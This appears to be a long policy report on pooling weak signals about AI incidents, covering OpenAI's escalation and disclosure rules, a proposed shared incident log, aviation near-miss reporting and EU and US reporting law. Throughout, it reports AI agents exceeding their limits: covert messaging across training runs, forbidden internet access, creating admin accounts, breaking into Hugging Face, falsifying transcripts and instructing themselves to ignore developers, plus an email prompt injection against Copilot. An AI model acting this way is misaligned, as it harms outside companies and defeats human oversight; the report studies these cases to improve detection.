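A retrospective search comes too late to change the runs it covers, but OpenAI can do some of the same work during training. It tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. This tracking pools reports more directly than anything in the escalation protocol. The flat overall rate in the old transcripts suggests the company should track severity separately from the total.

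Later safety reviews are another opportunity to combine reports. OpenAI says in its 18 November post that it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to customers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders, may examine the decision. A reviewer who received every alert from a model's training, including those staff had closed, could notice a recurring behavior that each responder had missed.

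### Targets for telling the public

In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written on the abandoned German website and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had treated those posts as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a traditional security incident. Both involved agents using outside services in ways OpenAI had not intended, so the label it chose greatly affected its response.

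OpenAI's handling of the website is also in dispute. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous people told Reuters that OpenAI had learned about the posts weeks before the news broke. The company said claims that its lawyers discouraged an investigation were false, but that denial doesn't establish when it learned of the posts.

The framework followed on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

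Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them, so a report can get a second review after one reviewer has closed it. But the employee must still be confident enough to object, which is difficult for someone who has seen only part of the incident.

OpenAI published six incidents the same day. In October 2025 and again in January 2026, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. In another case, agents used the package service to exchange answers across training runs. An unreleased model also wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 summaries with instructions of this kind, which suggest a pattern, though any one of them alone might look like a glitch.

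The October upload became public about eleven months later. The new targets can't shorten the time before someone notices and flags a case. They are also too slow to help a victim during an attack, since the break-in at Hugging Face lasted less than three days. Affected companies need a direct message much sooner, and OpenAI's planned decision rights include responsibility for sending one.

### Alarm volume and workload

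CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether responders have time to investigate each page properly.

Suppose OpenAI runs 5,000 research jobs a day and its monitors send staff a false page for 1 in 500 of them. Responders receive ten false pages a day, and if they can't clear a fifth of these in time, the 30-minute rule causes two needless pauses. If the monitors send a false page for 1 job in 50, there are 100 false pages and 20 needless pauses a day. Responders would then be under pressure to declare alarms false on little evidence, particularly if each pause delayed a colleague's work.

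OpenAI has software investigate an alert before paging anyone. The investigative agent can check the purpose of a test and run code to examine the evidence. This should remove many false alarms, but it leaves more dismissals to software. OpenAI already rechecks a random share of what its activation probes let through. It could similarly send people a small sample of the alerts the agent dismisses, which would show how often the agent is wrong without adding much work.

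### Checks by outsiders

Nearly all the evidence about how well the new rules work comes from OpenAI itself. In November, the company signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safety work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will receive records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. The intervention records could also show how quickly responders acted and how often they paused a run. METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

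Other researchers doubt the access is wide enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

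These limits matter more for some questions than for others. An assessor can measure the delay between a flag and a pause from the monitoring records alone, but may need to read a team's chat, or talk to someone OpenAI didn't choose, to find out whether the team mentioned a strange message to a colleague and then forgot about it.

### Whether staff will speak up

The disclosure framework relies on employees to flag cases, and the escalation protocol will also depend partly on their reports. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissal in early October left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and unsure what the rules allow. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three write that OpenAI was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along, and that they themselves followed the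 norms of the time.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express, its research leaders say that the policies on sensitive information were clear, that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Publishing the rules that applied in August would help settle whether they were clear.

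The letter is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is, because its authors no longer work at OpenAI and cite no survey or named examples. According to the letter, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many staff have been willing to take a public position on safety. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to report a problem in a colleague's project.

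Even moderate fear would be particularly harmful to pooling. Suppose ten employees each see a different sign of the same problem, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 97%, and the chance of at least three is 62%. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 65%, and the chance of at least three falls to 7%. OpenAI could check for such a decline by comparing the number of employee reports before and after the dismissals, adjusting for any change in the number of incidents.

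## A shared incident log: what it records and how it is used

Employees who are willing to report something strange still need to write it where other teams will look. A shared incident log is a single record that all monitors write to and all responders can search. OpenAI's technical report does not include one in its list of changes to incident response. A small company could keep such a log in a spreadsheet. It is harder to decide what people must write in it and what they must do when two entries match.

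### What an entry contains

A support agent might record the complaint about duplicate invoices like this:

| Field | Example | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Invoices sent Saturday 02:10 to 02:50; complaint Monday 09:40 | The event may be much older than the report |
| Model and version | Invoicing agent, version 4.2 | Separates a fault in one version from a fault in all of them |
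| Task | Send one invoice for a finished job | Shows what the agent was supposed to do |
| Observed behaviour | The client received the same invoice eleven times | Keeps the observation apart from any explanation |
| Shared identifiers | Account code, session number, name of the invoicing tool | Lets people and software find matching entries |
| Reporter's confidence | 2 out of 5 that the agent is at fault | Gives more information than an alarm |
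| Original evidence | Links to the ticket and the session | Lets someone look again with a better question |
| Who was told | Nobody yet | Shows which teams lack the information |
| Decision | Apologised to the customer; no investigation | Lets a later reader reconsider it |

The support agent knows only some of this, so software should copy the model version and the tool's name from the session. The customer has probably never heard of the tool, but its name connects the complaint with the rise in computing costs.

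Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the information investigators need into activity logs, system details and information about tools. Activity logs cover everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its instructions, the web pages it read, its reasoning and its actions. They also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. System details include the exact version, the settings and a record of recent changes. For each tool, investigators need its version, what it allowed the agent to do, any errors, and its state before and after the agent used it. In the invoice case, the activity log would show only an agent responding sensibly to an error message, but investigators could see from the tool's state that the first invoice had already gone out.

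Public accounts of incidents usually lack this material. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices omit the prompts, reasoning and change records that would explain why the assistant complied.

Their list is for explaining an incident that someone has already recognised, whereas a shared log has to help people recognise one. An entry in the log therefore needs only enough detail to match it with other entries, plus links to the remaining detail. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which a report contains redacted logs and basic facts about the system while the developer keeps the complete records for investigators.

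The fields for confidence, people told and decisions are not on their list because they describe the company's staff rather than the AI system. OpenAI's case shows why they belong in the log, since outsiders still can't tell whom the May team told about the message board. For confidence, a scale of four or five levels should be enough. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing scheme for classifying AI failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential". This is better than nothing, but a hunch and a strong suspicion would both be marked "potential".

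Each entry needs a plain description of the observed behaviour as well as a category. Categories make searching easier, but they go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would probably class most of today's incidents as "other". If the log keeps the description, someone can re-sort old entries when a better category appears.

The log should also record changes to the system, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic had complaints about Claude and a record of its load-balancing change, but no clear way to connect them. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording changes to a model's training and scaffolding with each new version. The Claude faults arose in the servers, so the log should include server changes too.

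### Rules for writing and linking entries

Staff should record observations they think are probably harmless, because the value of a report depends on what other teams have seen. They should also record near misses, including forbidden actions that a control blocked. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not open the files for its spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet and failed. The agents' early attempts after the July rebuild also failed. A blocked attempt shows that an agent is trying to get out, even if a security team could reasonably treat it as a sign that its defences work. In both cases, other agents succeeded within three weeks.

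Reviewers should each record a verdict before reading anyone else's. If three reviewers each judge transcripts correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the figure stays at 70%, although the log shows three people in agreement. The software can discourage copying by showing reviewers every earlier observation but hiding the verdicts until they have entered their own.

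People should link related entries and never delete them. A duplicate may contain an important detail that the other entries lack, and staff can undo a wrong link but not a deletion. If an entry is wrong, its author can add a correction below it.

Because the log keeps duplicates, it is more important to count reports carefully. Several reports based on one source should count once, as when three engineers report what they saw on the same dashboard. An engineer who reads the dashboard and then examines the agent's transcript has two sources. A monitor that repeats the same alarm every hour has made only one report.

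Each group of linked entries needs a named owner, who must read all the entries together, decide what to do and write down the reason. The owner doesn't have to repair anything. Without an owner, everyone who opens the group can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

When a new entry matches a closed one, the software should reopen the old entry and notify the owner and the person who closed it. That person may be best placed to explain what the new evidence changes, and reopening the entry does not necessarily mean their decision was wrong.

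### OpenAI's warnings as log entries

The log entries below are reconstructed from OpenAI's published accounts. OpenAI did not write them, and the rule that links them is invented. Under this rule, a group of log entries gets an owner when two separate sources report the same kind of forbidden behaviour in the same service within 60 days. Later security reports about that service join the group. From then on, nobody may restart suspended work that uses the service until the owner has read every entry and approved the restart.

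| Entry | Observation | Identifiers | Earlier match | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. About 26 May, an internal team | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | Package service, training run | None | Leave the entry open |
| B. 27 June, on-call staff | Port scanning, traced to a test whose agents used the board | Package service, ExploitGym | A: same service, unauthorised messages | Appoint an owner to review both |
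| C. 5 July, incident responders | An outage and an unauthorised administrator account | Package service, account name | A and B: same service | Reopen B; owner must approve the restart |
| D. 19 July, security tool and responders | Unusual account activity | Package service, then ExploitGym | A, B and C | Give responders the whole group at once |

The rule takes effect on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. Agents had created two administrator accounts in the package service the evening before. An owner who checked the account list that day could have found them eight days before OpenAI's responders found evidence of the compromise.

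Only the package service connects all four entries. The name ExploitGym connects B and D but not A, because the May sighting came from a training run. The administrator account in C matches no other entry, because nobody had reported it before. Names that agents create are poor identifiers because agents can keep making new ones. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories (storage areas in the service) that the models had used for messages.

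Even a search for the service's name might not have connected A and B. OpenAI ran more than one copy of Artifactory, and by 17 June agents were also coordinating on a second one. If A and B concerned different copies and each entry contained only a machine name, the names would not have matched. Recording the software's name as well would solve this, but searches would return more irrelevant results.

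The time limit matters just as much. A and B are about 32 days apart, so a rule that compared only the past 30 days would probably have missed the match, and nobody would have become the owner in June.

The log might also have helped on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. On 26 May, agents in another research job had used leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI does not report that the May team knew about this. But if entry A had listed the outside addresses that agents had reached, including Hugging Face's, a search for the company's name would have found the entry. The match would have given OpenAI a reason to suspect its own agents, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May event with the July attack.

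Much of this still depends on judgement. The May team would have had to think its observation worth recording, and both teams would have had to classify the board as unauthorised communication rather than a permitted feature. Even after reading A and B on 27 June, the owner could have agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue. The case for waiting was much stronger by 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its security tests, because the group also contained a compromised service, so the log would have been more likely to delay that restart than to stop the June run.

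The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows how the incident ended can choose a rule that would have worked, and OpenAI hasn't published the ordinary reports that the same rule would have linked by mistake.

### Aviation and the missing reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, the crew of another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for sharing such details with pilots at other companies.

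The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then paid for a shared reporting system. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because NASA neither investigates accidents nor enforces the rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for clarification. If several people report the same event, analysts combine the reports into one record, which keeps each person's view without counting the event more than once. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the originals.

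A 2023 case shows why it helps to collect reports from people in different jobs. Pilots circling near a navigation beacon at Gipper, in the area covered by Chicago's control centre, had a chart that showed a different turn direction from the one on the controllers' chart. Each chart would have looked correct to the people who used it. ASRS issued a notice, and an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and promised to have the charts corrected that October.

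ASRS cannot order repairs, but it reports selected hazards to organisations that can. From 1976 to the end of 2023, it received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts are still useful because researchers and airlines can search the published records for patterns.

People have been reporting to ASRS for 50 years, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, so a system that protects its reporters can attract them in large numbers. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to the 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Voluntary reports can't show how common a hazard is either, because a rise may mean only that more people have decided to report.

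An AI company could not copy the system exactly. Five working days is too slow when agents can break into another company and finish in less than three days. Destroying the originals protects pilots, but an AI investigator may need the transcript months later. The AI system usually won't report its own near misses, so the company needs monitors that record blocked attempts.

Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that AI has no widely adopted near-miss system. Conflicting definitions are part of the reason. The OECD defines an AI incident by harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm. Public collections depend largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and an agent's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory doesn't make the news unless the laboratory announces it. A company's own log can avoid the argument over definitions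 by recording every such event and letting later readers sort them.

### Incident documents and alert correlation

Companies that run large online services already keep shared records during emergencies. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, one person becomes the incident commander, whose most important duty is to maintain a live document that several people can edit at once. The document can be messy but must be usable, with the most important information at the top, and the team keeps it for later analysis. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* has fields for a summary, the current status, each responder's role and the conditions for closing the incident.

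A live incident document helps only after someone has declared an incident. Google's team declares one if fixing the problem requires a second team, if customers can see an outage, or if the problem is still unsolved after an hour's concentrated analysis. None of these criteria clearly applied at OpenAI on 27 June. The on-call staff had traced the scanning to its source, no customer was affected, and they thought nothing needed fixing. A live document would probably have begun on 5 July, without the two earlier reports. A shared log could have supplied those reports, and reading every match could have been a condition for closing the incident.

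Google's rule for handing over command would also suit the owner of a linked group, because a group can stay open for weeks. The outgoing commander tells the successor plainly that the job is now theirs and stays on the call until they confirm it. Google claims that its methods have shortened the average time to recovery, but it gives no figures, and its main illustration is an invented emergency, told once with a bad response and once with a good one. Google's *Incident Response* also advises declaring incidents "early and often", which in an AI company would make more of the ambiguous cases visible.

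Security centres use alert correlation to solve a different part of the problem. Their software groups alerts that share a machine, account or network address within a set period, and an analyst opens the group as one case. Hugging Face's detection of the July intrusion is evidence that the method can detect an attack by AI agents, though it was slow in that case.

Correlating raw alerts would probably not have been enough at OpenAI, because only the employees' findings included the message board that connected the May and June reports. A correlation system needs such findings as well as machine data, so responders have to record their conclusions in the log before they close an alert.

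An AI company could test its log by adapting another Google practice, in which engineers role-play emergencies that colleagues elsewhere may already have solved. The company could take a past incident, disguise the names, mix its early reports with several hundred ordinary ones and give them all to staff who don't know the case. Half would use a shared log and half separate queues. The exercise would measure how often and how quickly each group found the connection between the incident's reports, and how many false connections it made. It would also test whether people act on a match, which a replay by software can't do.

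### Objections

A log that accepts every weak report can stay manageable if reports must match on both the service and the kind of behaviour. Suppose people and monitors write 200 reports a month, spread evenly over 40 services and 20 kinds of behaviour. If reports only have to share a service, each new one will match about ten from the previous two months by chance. If they must also describe the same kind of behaviour, the average falls to one chance match for every two reports. That makes 100 a month, which one person could check at a rate of five each working day. But if the number of reports doubles, the number of chance matches quadruples, and a busy service such as OpenAI's package store would produce far more than its share of them.

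ASRS handles the volume of reports by coding only some of them in full. NASA (2017) describes a short screening record for every report, with the month, place, type of aircraft and kind of event. Analysts do the full coding for every incident on a list of serious types, such as near mid-air collisions and loss of control. An AI company could likewise store a few fields for each weak report and ask people to complete the rest only after a match. That would work for employees' reports and selected alerts, but the 100,000 or so transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week are too many to log this way, so software would have to group them first.

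Private data is a more serious difficulty, since a log that many teams can search would expose any conversations it contained to all of them. Ezell and colleagues note that people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the full record. A log entry could contain only that ID and a code for the account, instead of the conversation itself. A support agent could then see that two reports concern the same customer without having permission to open the transcript. However, all teams must use the same codes, and anyone who obtains both the log and the key to the codes can identify the customers.

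Deleting transcripts quickly also protects users, but it can leave an entry linked to a transcript that no longer exists. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the evidence for a sighting on 26 May would have been lost two days before the match on 27 June. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period for keeping complete logs, with extensions for investigations and for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a customer's money. Nobody knows in advance which entries will be matched, so writing an entry should preserve its evidence for at least as long as the period the matching rule covers. If a customer has arranged for the provider to keep nothing, a full investigation may be impossible.

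Lawyers may object that the log would document what the company knew and when. California argues in its lawsuit that the July attack was foreseeable, and a linked group dated 27 June would have made that easier to prove. Managers could therefore prefer to telephone rather than write an entry. In aviation, the FAA addresses a similar reluctance by protecting people who report. Someone who tells ASRS about an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if it involved no crime or accident and they had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule. After more than 1.4 million submissions, NASA reported that the system had never exposed a reporter's identity.

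A company can promise its employees similar protection, but it can't promise itself immunity. Only the authorities that enforce the law can grant immunity, as the FAA did, so the objection is strongest for a company acting alone. Even then, avoiding the log mainly prevents the company's own staff from seeing the connection in time, because a court could still reconstruct the same sequence from tickets, chat messages and transcripts.

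Shared records can also spread mistaken opinions. Hiding verdicts helps, but a title such as "harmless loop" is itself a verdict, so titles should describe only what happened. AI monitors can also be influenced by the log. If a reviewer model reads it before judging a transcript, the model's flag partly repeats what others have written, and anyone who counts that flag as a separate source will overestimate the evidence. The model should judge the transcript before seeing any related entries. In an emergency, responders may not have time to make separate judgements and should read everything immediately, as long as the log records that they did.

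Finally, the company must keep the log where the AI systems it describes can neither read nor alter it.

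## Legal duties to pass reports from a system's users to its maker and to regulators

A shared incident log connects the teams inside one company. If an AI system's maker sells it to hundreds of organisations, each customer may see a small part of the same fault, and none can search another's log. Usually only the maker deals with all of them, so pooling their observations depends on whether customers tell the maker what went wrong.

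### One odd result in each hospital

Suppose 300 hospitals use the same AI program to rank emergency patients by urgency, and each treats 20,000 such patients a year. About once a year in each hospital, the program ranks a gravely ill patient as able to wait. A nurse usually notices, moves the patient up and writes a line in the ward's log, but one mistake in 20,000 looks like bad luck to the hospital.

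If every hospital reported its cases to the maker, the maker would have 300 to compare. It might find that 240 of the patients were taking beta blockers, which slow the heart. The program relies heavily on the pulse, and these drugs can keep the pulse normal in someone who is bleeding internally. A hospital with one case a year would need many years to notice the pattern.

The maker could also detect a change that no single hospital can. Suppose each hospital averaged one odd result every two years until a software update doubled the rate. A hospital would have at least one odd result in 39% of years before the update and 63% of years after it, so its staff could learn very little from a single year. The maker's total would rise from about 150 a year to 300, while chance alone would typically change it by about 12. Even if hospitals reported only a tenth of their cases, the count would rise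 from 15 to 30, and without a change in the rate, a count that high would occur in fewer than one year in 2,000.

### The route of a report under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the maker of a system its "provider" and an organisation that uses it a "deployer". Most of the Act's reporting rules concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes programs for ranking emergency patients.

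Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospital, to monitor a high-risk system according to the maker's instructions and to inform the maker "where relevant". The hospital therefore decides whether one odd ranking is relevant, although the maker can influence that decision by asking in its instructions for every such case. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a hospital keeps them only that long and has one odd result a year, it will usually have deleted the record of one before the next occurs.

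If the hospital has reason to think the program may endanger people even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the maker or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the program. The duty to stop protects patients, but it also gives a busy emergency department a reason not to describe its doubts as a risk.

Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to pool weak reports. But the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a maker that wants more data than Article 26 guarantees has to ask for it in its contracts.

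The strictest duties begin when someone is badly hurt. Suppose that in 3 of the 300 cases nobody corrects the ranking in time, and one patient dies and two suffer lasting harm. The maker must report these serious incidents to the authorities of the countries where they happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the full text of this duty. A report is due as soon as the maker establishes that the system caused the harm, or that a link is reasonably likely, and in any case within these limits:

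| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's legal protections | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the maker "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital waits a week before telling the maker about the death, the maker may have only three days left. The maker may send an incomplete report first, which helps when nobody yet understands the incident. It must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. National authorities must notify the European Commission immediately, so the Commission can compare serious incidents from different countries.

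The cause is hard to establish. A doctor who sees one death may reasonably blame the patient's illness, while a maker that knew about the beta blockers in 240 other cases would suspect the program. Recognising a death as a serious incident can therefore depend on weak reports that hospitals had no clear duty to send.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these judgements by 2 August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents the draft, dated 26 September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft's examples of a malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. The triage errors would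 therefore count as malfunctions, but they would be reportable only if they led to serious harm.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed part of this route before it began. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

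| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Hospitals inform the maker (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| The maker collects data and reports serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Makers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025; the Commission gained powers to enforce it on 2 August 2026 |

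The middle row needs explaining because the Omnibus postpones the section that defines which systems are high-risk, but doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name. It also exempts systems already on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Together, these provisions appear to mean that the reporting duty will apply to almost no systems until December 2027.

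The exemption could last much longer for some products. The Omnibus explains that a maker that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling the same model without extra obligations while the design stays the same. A maker that sold the triage program to one hospital in November 2027 could sell it to the other 299 in 2028, and none of them would have to report odd results under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may include those used in many public hospitals.

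The EU attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. This is a good reason to postpone detailed design requirements, which makers can't easily meet without standards. It is a weaker reason to postpone Article 26, because a hospital doesn't need a technical standard to tell a supplier that its program ranked a dying patient last.

The Omnibus also dropped the Commission's power to impose a common template for makers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives makers flexibility, but regulators will find it harder to compare their data if makers choose different fields and categories.

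### The separate duty for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their makers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the deadlines added by the Commission's reporting template. They largely match those in Article 73, but add a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The maker then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

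The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites Commission officials as saying that both companies told them about their agents' attacks on other companies before the incidents became public. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day, so the Commission probably heard within about a day. But the warnings of May and June would probably not have qualified as serious incidents, so the Commission learned of the attack under this duty but not of those warnings.

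Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A laboratory incident is an obvious example, because the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. Most of the agents in July ran on a model that had not yet been put on the market.

### What the duties leave out

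The threshold of serious harm keeps most of the evidence from regulators. In the hospital example, they would learn of 3 cases but not of the 297 that nurses corrected, even though all 300 might have the same cause. Three patients in three countries may also have too little in common for anyone at the Commission to see a pattern.

Reports about the same program can also go to different places, depending on who built it and how the law classifies it.

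| If the triage program is... | A report of harm to a patient goes to... |
|---|---|
| Built by a company that doesn't make the underlying model | The authority of the country where the harm occurred |
| Built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside it | The AI Office, which informs the authority of the country where the maker or its representative is based |
| A medical device | The authorities for medical devices; only breaches of fundamental rights fall under Article 73 |

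The middle route, which the Omnibus created, could leave out the country where the harm occurred. If a patient is harmed in France and the maker's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must pass the information to the Irish authority, but the provision does not mention the French one. The route does give the AI Office a better view of incidents across countries. For medical devices, EU law already treats events that might have led to serious harm as reportable, so an error that a nurse corrected could be reportable under device law but not under the AI Act.

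Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three more channels for sending reports to the AI Office. Individuals and organisations use a complaints form and must identify themselves. Engineers and other insiders can use an anonymous inbox. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its maker through the third channel. Separate channels make sense because these groups need different protection. But a patient, an engineer and a software company could each report part of one fault, so the AI Office will need to search all three channels for reports about the same product.

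Regulators can't always combine the information they receive. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines. According to the Omnibus's explanatory text, officials may use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If a search engine's AI summaries gave dangerous medical advice, the Commission might hold relevant evidence gathered under both laws and be unable to use it together. The restriction protects companies' rights of defence but makes incidents somewhat harder to detect.

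Other customers may also not learn of a fault, because Article 73 doesn't require the maker or the authorities to warn them. Article 20 requires a maker to correct, disable or recall its system and, where applicable, inform deployers, but only once it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements. The Omnibus has postponed this duty along with Article 26. While the maker is still investigating a suspicious pattern, the Act doesn't clearly require it to tell the other 299 hospitals to check patients on beta blockers by hand.

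### California and New York

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put the duty to report "critical safety incidents" on the developers of the most advanced models, not on organisations that use them, such as hospitals. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted California's definition of these incidents after dropping an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

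| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| When | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

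The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. This last category is broader than anything in the EU definition because it doesn't require harm to anyone.

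In other respects the American threshold is much higher. The hospital program's errors would almost certainly fall below it, and the break-in at Hugging Face might too, because it injured nobody. The agents falsified parts of their transcripts, so a lawyer could argue that they deceived OpenAI, but the lawyer would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California lets members of the public report incidents, which gives its emergency office a source of information besides the developers.

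### Public databases as the widest pool

Public databases accept cases from any country and any kind of AI system. The AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media. It defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident. The nurses' 297 corrections might count as hazards, but news media are unlikely to report them. The Commission wants its reporting to align with the OECD's, which could make it easier to compare official reports with cases elsewhere.

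A database can show that a kind of failure exists, but estimating its risk from the number of entries also requires knowing how widely people use the systems involved and what share of incidents they report. If the hospitals' reports rise from 15 to 30 a year, the update may have doubled the errors, or the errors may have stayed at 150 while hospitals began reporting a fifth of them instead of a tenth.

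Public-health officials have a similar problem with disease. Many sick people never see a doctor, so officials assume from the start that their reports are incomplete and noisy. In 2026, researchers applied this approach to AI by dividing the emergence of a type of incident into six phases. A panel of specialists judges which phase a given type of incident has reached, using database entries, statistical tools and their own knowledge of the field.

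The researchers tested the method on autonomous vehicles, whose makers must report incidents. These reports provide a reliable rate of incidents per distance travelled to compare with incomplete public data. The researchers also applied the method to deepfakes, which have no obvious equivalent of distance travelled, so a panel's conclusion about them is harder to check. The triage program is more like the vehicles, since its maker could divide the number of errors by the number of patients it ranked. The maker would still need to estimate how many errors hospitals never reported, perhaps by reviewing every case in a few hospitals.

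### Whether more reporting should be compulsory

Sidhu and colleagues report that some researchers want the law to cover all incidents and near misses, however minor. The main benefit is that regulators would learn of more cases, 300 instead of 3 in the hospital example. Honest companies would also no longer be at a disadvantage for publishing their faults while less careful rivals appear to have none. Compulsory reports can provide a rate against which to check voluntary ones, as in the vehicle example.

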